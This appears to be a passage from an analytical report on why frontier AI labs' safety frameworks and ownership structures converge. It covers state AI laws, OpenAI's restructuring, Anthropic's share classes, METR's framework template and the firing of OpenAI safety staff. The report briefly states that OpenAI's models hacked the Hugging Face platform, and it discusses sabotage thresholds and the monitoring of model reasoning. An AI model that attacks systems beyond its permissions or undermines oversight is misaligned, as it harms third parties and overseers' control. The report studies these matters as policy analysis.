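CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. California tried both kinds. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Google DeepMind opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators also narrowed Wiener's next bill, SB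 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the concessions to opponents included dropping a requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and letting companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Legislators also replaced the term "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks". Meta had already called its policy the Frontier AI Framework, although the words are generic enough for this to be a coincidence.

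An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 the legislature replaced the text with one that "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

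Lobbying accounts for some of this, but the labs did not all want the same thing. Anthropic published a template for a transparency law in 2025, while legislators were debating these bills, and then endorsed SB 53. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but in August 2026 asked California to make it stricter. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Edelman found something similar in American employment law, where the regulated organizations helped decide what compliance meant.

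CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped write the European code and the American bills, rather than governments simply copying the labs. Its comparison is also limited as evidence of copying because it represents the industry with Anthropic's 2025 proposal for legislators instead of the frameworks that labs actually follow. The proposal may match the bills closely only because Anthropic knew what legislators were likely to accept. The report does cite an Oxford study that compared the labs' actual frameworks with the European code and found a great deal of overlap.

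Legislators also added provisions that Anthropic's 2023 policy did not contain. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and it protects employees who report serious risks. The 10²⁶ compute cutoff comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The labs and METR appear to have supplied the idea of a framework with thresholds and safeguards, while governments appear to have decided which companies must have one and what they must report.

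### How a law can fix an imitated form in place

Even if SB 53 began as a copy of what the labs were doing, the California law now prevents the large labs it covers from withdrawing their frameworks, which any lab could do before 2026. Anthropic gave this as a reason to welcome the law, writing that labs could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified.

Legislatures can also get stuck on an early version of a law. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts moved rapidly toward it once there was a version companies could accept. Newsom had encouraged this by calling the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law with the same core requirements,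 which would also override state laws on AI development for three years. A lab founded in 2028 could have a framework much like Anthropic's because the law requires it, even if nobody there had read Anthropic's. States can still diverge, however, as Illinois did when it approved a bill requiring outside evaluations, a requirement California had removed.

But these laws do much more to preserve the topics a framework covers than its strictness. A lab in California can raise its thresholds or weaken its safeguards as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. If several labs did so one after another, they would all still comply, and their frameworks would cover the same ten topics with lower standards for each.

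Enforcement is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public found out because OpenAI chose to reveal it. California has since passed two laws to set standards for AI auditors, but the ban on unregistered auditors does not begin until 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

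### Early government access to models

In 2026 the US government also began to press for access to the most capable models before their release. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April. The White House then considered requiring companies to prove such models safe before release. According to CSIS, the executive order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

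The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS reports that the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which means it now covers every frontier lab except Meta. The scheme is voluntary, but labs have strong reasons to cooperate. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A government that can cut off a model's customers has something close to a licensing power. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms this is coercive pressure, because the labs depend on the government's goodwill to sell their products.

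The arrangement makes the labs' release processes alike in one step by letting officials test a powerful model before customers can use it. It does not set common capability thresholds, specify safeguards, determine who in each company approves a release, or require the labs to publish anything. The same federal body has agreements to test models from four of the five frontier labs, so if the labs' testing practices become more similar under this arrangement, the government is a more likely cause than imitation.

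## The case that investors decide ownership and control

Governments have strongly influenced what the labs publish but, with one exception, have done little to change who owns them. Investors are a more likely influence on ownership, because a lab needs billions of dollars to train its models and investors can attach conditions to the money. The best test is to ask who wanted each change in a lab's ownership or charter. Investors pushed OpenAI into issuing ordinary shares in 2025. But they have had much less influence over who controls the labs, and at several of them they have accepted shares that give them almost no say.

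### The profit cap that nobody copied

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and expected donations to pay for its research. According to OpenAI (2024), it received $137 million in cash donations, along with some free or discounted computing. The founders soon doubted that donations would be enough. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a 2017 email in which co-founder Elon Musk wrote of a need to "change course" to keep up with business demands.

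In 2018 the nonprofit published the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles and not the legal document that created the organization. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also made an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

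By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion, so it created a new kind of company, which it called "capped-profit", that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of" struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

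The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

OpenAI created a company because it needed capital, but it seems to have set the unusual terms itself. Investors accepted those terms, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that same year.

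None of the other four frontier labs adopted a profit cap like OpenAI's. If labs copied the ownership structure of the most successful lab, the cap should have spread, especially after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous in 2022.

### Public benefit corporations at Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's founders chose a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must consider profit, the company's stated purpose, and the people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A public benefit corporation has no limit on profits, so investors could own ordinary stock.

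Anthropic's founders knew about OpenAI's structure and chose a different one. TIME wrote in 2024 that Anthropic "prides itself on being structured differently from OpenAI", which seems to fit Beckert's case of an organization that rejects a model to assert its own identity. Anthropic's structure also suited investors better than a cap on returns would have, but this doesn't show that they asked for it.

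Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual structure. xAI's structure only loosely resembled OpenAI's, since OpenAI was then a capped-profit company under a nonprofit. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

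xAI did not keep the form for long. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada's records, the company had given it up by May 9, 2024. xAI also raised $6 billion in 2024, so its investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but Musk was in control and could have made the change for his own reasons. He has since folded xAI into SpaceX, which is not a public benefit corporation either.

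Two newer labs with founders from OpenAI also chose different charters. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, set up Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence as a conventional for-profit company. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in both, which is some evidence that investors usually leave the choice of charter to the founders.

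### The money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors were more demanding. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion, then the largest venture capital deal ever, from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. It had promised to become a more traditional for-profit company within two years, according to CSET's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion But Departures Point to Difficult Transition* (2024). The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI missed the deadline, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

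The next round made even more money, up to $20 billion, depend on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out an investment of up to $40 billion, with other investors supplying up to $10 billion of it. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more that December, provided it restructured by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would fall to $10 billion.

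When SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, it still required OpenAI to complete the restructuring, according to Muppidi's *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*. OpenAI did so on October 28, 2025. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that SoftBank paid on December 26 and then owned about 11 percent of the company.

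OpenAI attributed the change to investors. It wrote in December 2024 that they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" when investing on this scale. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, added that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure. The lawyers had good reason to make the restructuring sound unavoidable, since they were asking a regulator not to block it, but SoftBank's published terms support their account.

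SoftBank's condition required "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", which means changing who gets paid, in what order and how much. The published terms do not cover who appoints the directors.

Investors may have wanted that to change as well. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article about the lawyers' letter, says that investors reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after its board briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. OpenAI's original plan was partly meant to reassure them. In May 2025, however, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and key investors appear to have accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites Altman as saying that SoftBank had reaffirmed it would invest up to $30 billion. The investors did insist on removing the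 cap.

Employees as well as investors wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI's lawyers also complained that the old structure didn't offer employees "easy-to-understand equity" when competitors were trying to hire them. *Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies, and that pressure on their mission therefore comes from everyone they pay in equity as well as from traditional stockholders.

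Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and its gains from the restructuring were largely commercial. It kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it. Microsoft ended up with roughly 27 percent of the company and no power to appoint directors.

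### Why the nonprofit stayed in control

The plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it operates. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which under OpenAI's mission means all of humanity. She opened a review on October 9, 2024, a week after the $6.6 billion funding round. Former employees and charities later petitioned her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan.

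On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice gave the attorneys general more of the credit, attributing the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had reason to claim credit, and OpenAI had reason to flatter two officials whose approval it still needed. Musk was also suing the company at the time. Even so, the attorneys general are the most likely cause, because they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring and they made the nonprofit's continued control a condition of not doing so.

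The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes how the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The foundation holds Class N shares, which give it sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can vote on directors, except for more of its ordinary Class B stock. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its Class N rights. The foundation also kept the committee that can halt a model's release on safety grounds.

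Control of OpenAI is now quite separate from ownership, since the foundation appoints the whole board but owns about a quarter of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26 percent when the restructuring was completed, slightly less than Microsoft. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

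People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two boards were also nearly identical at first, with seven of the foundation's eight directors sitting on both. The attorneys general required a second director to leave the company's board within a year.

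This kind of government pressure keeps the labs different from one another. Jennings and Bonta had so much power over OpenAI only because it had started as a charity, so they could not have asked Meta or SpaceX to put a nonprofit in charge.

The agreements also preserved the 2018 Charter. California requires the company to publish it, and Delaware's conditions say the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But OpenAI's leaders no longer seem committed to it. Altman (2026) published a new set of principles that April in *Our principles*. The new set leaves out the promise to step aside for a safer rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

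### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

OpenAI pointed to its rivals when it chose its new corporate structure. In his letter to employees on May 5, 2025, Altman called the public benefit corporation "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs", named Anthropic and xAI as examples, and wrote, "We think it makes sense for us, too." OpenAI's announcement the previous December had promised investors "conventional terms like others in this space".

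Of the four frontier labs other than OpenAI, only Anthropic was a public benefit corporation (PBC) when Altman called the form standard. Altman wrongly counted xAI as one too, though it had dropped the form a year before. OpenAI's lawyers repeated the error ten days later, when they told California's attorney general that xAI was "a Nevada-incorporated PBC". Altman's statement looks like a clear admission of imitation, but these facts weaken it as evidence.

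The mistake doesn't rule out imitation, since a company can only copy what it thinks its peers are doing. An Associated Press report that Fortune (2025) carried in May also listed xAI among the public benefit corporations. A bigger problem for the imitation explanation is that Altman was defending a decision in public, and a comparison with respected companies is a useful defense even if it played no part in the decision. OpenAI's lawyers would also have known about the form without Anthropic's example, because it is in Delaware's corporate law.

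Investors probably didn't require a public benefit corporation either. An ordinary corporation could have issued the same shares, and Altman said raising money would "maybe be easier" as a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI's mission ruled this out. The most plausible inference is that investors made OpenAI issue ordinary stock, its mission and the attorneys general made an ordinary company hard to justify, and Anthropic had already shown that a public benefit corporation could attract large investments. If so, OpenAI copied the type of company from Anthropic but not the way Anthropic chooses its board.

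### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Its share structure is a variation on dual-class stock, in which a company sells shares with few votes to the public while insiders, usually the founders, keep shares with many. SpaceX went public in 2026 with the standard version, which gives insiders' shares ten votes each. Musk has a claim to about 42 percent of the company's cash flows but controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

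The table describes Anthropic's five share classes, based on the filing and Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
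| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share outvotes everyone else on nearly everything except the directors chosen by the trust, and it elects the rest of the board. New share issues cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

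The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would gain influence as the founders left. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that until the founders leave, they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Lichtenberg's title says Anthropic borrowed from Mark Zuckerberg and Musk. The aim is similar, and both men's companies were public before Anthropic filed. But Zuckerberg and Musk have extra votes on shares they own, so they would normally lose votes if they gave those shares away. Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, together about a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures, and have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Ten votes per share would not have guaranteed them a majority for long, so they separated the votes from the shares completely.

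Anthropic calls its structure "novel", mainly because of the trust's right to pick most of its directors. Zuckerberg and Musk did not give an outside body that right. Anthropic also did not copy OpenAI's share classes. Both companies have a Class N, but OpenAI's is its most powerful class, while Anthropic's has almost no votes. The N presumably stands for "nonprofit" at OpenAI and "nonvoting" at Anthropic.

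### Investors, lawyers and founders

Dual-class stock is hard to explain by investor demand, because large investors have campaigned against it for years and it keeps spreading. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The proportion was already 46 percent in 2021 and 44 percent in 2023, according to Cooley's *Considerations for Implementing a Multi-Class Share Structure* (2025). Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, though this may only mean that the most promising companies are the ones that can get investors to accept the structure.

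Labs may also resemble each other because of their lawyers. A law firm that advises many companies has good reason to reuse terms that investors and courts already understand, and Cooley's guide shows that such advice is easy to find. Tallarita (2024) found that most dual-class companies choose similar or identical terms even though they could tailor them. SpaceX's ten-vote shares fit this pattern. Two labs could therefore end up with the same share structure because their lawyers started from the same template, even if neither lab had studied the other. But this doesn't explain Anthropic's Class F or OpenAI's foundation, whose terms are far from standard.

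Bargaining power explains more. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and needed far more than that to keep up with competitors, so investors could threaten to withhold money. Anthropic was in a much stronger position when it filed to go public. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and was profitable. Its founders could offer the public shares that, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Musk and Zuckerberg had enough votes of their own to refuse investors' demands.

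Large technology companies may also prefer not to have votes. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Microsoft does not control OpenAI "as a matter of antitrust law". Amazon and Google could face the same question about Anthropic. That might be why they hold non-voting shares, although neither the filing's cover nor Lichtenberg gives that reason.

As a result, all five labs have converged on protecting whoever is in charge from outside shareholders, who have mostly settled for a share of the profits. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have shares with unequal votes, Anthropic has proposed its own version, and OpenAI's foundation appoints the board, which gives it power far out of proportion to its stake. But control rests with different parties: a charity at OpenAI, a trust and seven founders at Anthropic, and individual founders at the other three companies.

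OpenAI may be the next test, since Bloomberg describes it as also poised to go public. If Altman or his colleagues wanted a special share that elects directors, like the one Anthropic's founders have, California's memorandum would require the foundation to approve it first.

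## The case that people and professional circles carry the rules

Investor pressure can't explain why labs with very different owners have very similar safety frameworks. One possible reason is that the people behind the frameworks come from the same small professional circle. In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper on training AI systems with human feedback. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. A third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Of the others, Shane Legg had already co-founded DeepMind, and Paul Christiano later started the nonprofit that METR grew out of.

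If people like these took the same ideas to different organizations, the frameworks would look alike without any lab copying another. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, which Beckert saw in the Freiburg School's influence on German competition law.

### Who moved, and when

Most of the known paths run through OpenAI.

| Person | At OpenAI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Staff until 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
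| Paul Christiano | Staff from 2017 to 2021; on the foundation's board since September 2026 | Founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021; early trustee of Anthropic's trust; head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | On the board from 2017 to 2021 | Helped METR develop the idea of frameworks in 2023; joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Staff from 2021 to May 2024 | At DeepMind before OpenAI; at Anthropic since May 2024 |
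| John Schulman | Co-founder; left in August 2024 | At Anthropic until February 2025; now chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab |

Christiano's career is the best example. He has held posts at the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and at the federal body that tests models from four of the five frontier labs, and he now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped "all frontier companies strengthen safety oversight" and that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's own practices.

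But the dates rule out some of these moves as causes. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their first frameworks, so they can't be why those documents were similar, though they might have influenced later versions. Anthropic's switch to separate capability thresholds in October 2024 is what we would expect if former OpenAI staff had brought OpenAI's practice with them. However, Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy at about the same time, and Anthropic was also discussing thresholds with other companies, so we can't tell from the timing who was responsible.

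Anthropic's founders and Christiano left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, early enough to influence the safety frameworks that labs wrote later. But OpenAI had no such framework yet for them to bring along. It had a nonprofit board, a profit cap and a promise to step aside for a safer rival, and Anthropic's founders reproduced none of these. They more likely shared worries, such as models escaping human control, and a belief that labs should test for such dangers. This is an inference, but it would explain why the labs' frameworks are so much more alike than their boards.

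### METR and the first framework

Anthropic published the first framework but did not come up with the idea alone. In April 2023, Christiano told *The Economist* that ARC was considering an industry standard for AI safety. ARC's evaluations team, which became METR that December, developed the idea with help from Karnofsky, who was then running a large charitable funder. Anthropic developed its policy with that team, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

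The general proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out a week after Anthropic's policy. METR wanted every such policy to cover five things:

- **Limits:** which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue building more capable models
- **Protections:** which safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks
- **Evaluation:** how the company will catch early warning signs
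- **Response:** whether the company is prepared to pause if its safeguards fall behind
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises and criticize the policy

METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. It had been "consulting with several parties" and hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Labs were therefore hearing about the idea from METR at about the time they could first read Anthropic's version, which makes Anthropic's publication date weaker evidence that the others copied Anthropic. Even when OpenAI acknowledged, in December 2023, organizations that had published "Responsible Scaling Policies", it might have been including METR, which had used that phrase as a title.

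The wording of the labs' documents fits this explanation poorly, though. METR's post does not contain the three-month testing interval that Anthropic and Google DeepMind share. It also uses the term "information security" for protecting a model from theft, whereas Anthropic and then OpenAI wrote of "containment measures". The closest similarities between the labs' early documents are therefore more likely to come from Anthropic's text than from METR's. But METR also published a separate guide with sample language and advised companies privately, so it could still have been the source of some of these details.

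METR may also have given labs a way out of their commitments. In the same post, it suggested that a cautious lab could continue in some scenarios if rivals' continued scaling posed unacceptable risks and the lab had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The lab would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was continuing and that its own work was no longer safe. The idea behind relative-risk clauses, which let a lab take rivals' weaker safeguards into account when setting its own, was therefore available to every lab from the beginning. If several frameworks now have such a clause, the labs may have drawn on the same advice.

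Karnofsky's role shows how few people were involved. He helped METR pitch the idea to labs in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and from February 2025 pushed for the rewrite that became version 3.0. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who also came from OpenAI. Karnofsky now thinks frameworks have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously, and that other companies then try to match the visible results. If he is right, a lab that copied Anthropic's document without hiring such people would get little from it.

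### A framework with blanks to fill in

Professional circles can also influence companies that have never hired their members, by writing text for those companies. METR had a first version of its example framework, written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, while the European code was still a draft. It updated the example in August 2025, after the code was final, and again that November to cover California's law, six weeks before the law took effect.

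Much of METR's example is ready to use. METR wrote it in the first person plural, so a lab could paste in whole paragraphs as its own commitments. The table gives four of the example's capability thresholds and some of the corresponding safeguards.

| Risk | Example threshold | Example safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Half the time, the model solves hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Protect the weights from most attackers; check the identity of users who want advanced hacking abilities |
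| Chemical and biological weapons | The model makes a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Filter dangerous material out of the training data; show that thousands of hours of testing can't find a general way around the safeguards |
| Automated AI research | Half the time, the model completes projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles researchers' speed | Tell governments and the public; have a third party approve the argument that the model is safe to use internally |
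| Sabotage | The model could undermine the lab's own security or safety research | Monitor the model's reasoning; give AI agents limited permissions |

Other parts of METR's example are blank. In the section on harmful manipulation, METR tells the company in a bracketed note to define a measurable threshold. OpenAI's compliance framework also has no tiers for manipulation, and Anthropic's framework groups sabotage with loss of control, as METR's example does. These similarities suggest that the companies drew on METR's example, but they could easily have other causes. Nobody had a good test for manipulation, which could explain the missing tiers. Anthropic had been publishing research on sabotage since 2024, so METR may have learned from Anthropic.

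METR certainly borrowed from the labs in one place. To make the threshold for biological weapons more concrete, it pointed to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their developers had treated as possibly dangerous as a precaution. It suggested that any model with similar test scores should count as reaching the threshold. A company that adopted this passage would be copying the three leading labs indirectly, perhaps without having read their frameworks.

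The November edition also provides a way to test METR's influence. METR marked which passages it derived from the European code, which from California's law, and which from neither. The specific thresholds in METR's example are not in the code, so the law would not explain why a lab's framework had the same eight-hour and 100-death figures. Without such matches, the example shows only how a professional body could make frameworks alike. METR did not consider the text state-of-the-art or recommend it to companies that regulators did not require to write a framework.

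California requires large labs to address industry best practices. This gives METR more influence than a nonprofit would normally have, because lawyers who have to show what those practices are will find METR's comparisons and examples very convenient. In this case, professional and government pressure work together.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' staff also meet through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Zhang and colleagues note that the six members have agreed to share information about risks and safety. The Forum also publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice.

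Forum members' frameworks have more in common than those of other companies, as we would expect if the Forum makes its members more alike. In December 2025, the six members' frameworks included an average of almost nine of METR's nine common elements, while those of the other six companies on METR's list averaged six. SpaceXAI, the only frontier lab outside the Forum, was also the only frontier lab with any elements missing.

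This comparison is rough, and membership may not be the cause, because companies that already take these risks seriously are more likely to join. Meta joined in May 2024, before it had a framework, but that same week it also promised governments in Seoul that it would write one. G42 included all nine elements without being a member. The Forum probably matters more for details such as where to set a threshold, which Anthropic has said it discussed there.

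### What employees of rival labs agree on

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on the risk that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,224 according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such research.

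Senior scientists signed as well as junior safety researchers. The twenty most prominent signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer. Eight of the twenty worked at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and none at SpaceXAI. The remaining signatory of the twenty was Schulman, who wrote that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

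This is good evidence that a professional view extends across at least four of the five frontier labs. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier letter that VentureBeat reprinted in 2024, came from a much smaller group of current and former employees and mostly concerned their freedom to criticize their employers. By 2026 executives were signing too, and Mowshowitz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

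The executives' support also makes the statement harder to interpret, because an employee who signs something the chief executive has signed risks little and may be following the company rather than the profession. The statement also does little to strengthen any one lab's framework. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down, and asked for tools that would apply to everyone. In 2023, by contrast, METR had asked each lab to say when it would pause. If the profession has since come to think that pausing alone is pointless, shared norms could lead several labs to drop such promises at about the same time.

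### What an employer can stop

Three months after the statement, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

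OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

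The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

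Their public statements don't settle who is right, but the case shows a limit of the normative explanation whichever account is correct. According to the letter, Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Norms would spread between labs through work like this, but it depends on confidential information that the employer owns, and the employer decides what counts as sharing too much. Unlike doctors and lawyers, AI safety researchers who lose a job over professional standards have no license and no professional body that can take up the matter.

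OpenAI has lost safety staff before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to other work. A former colleague described him in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* as the only safety leader there with any real power. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

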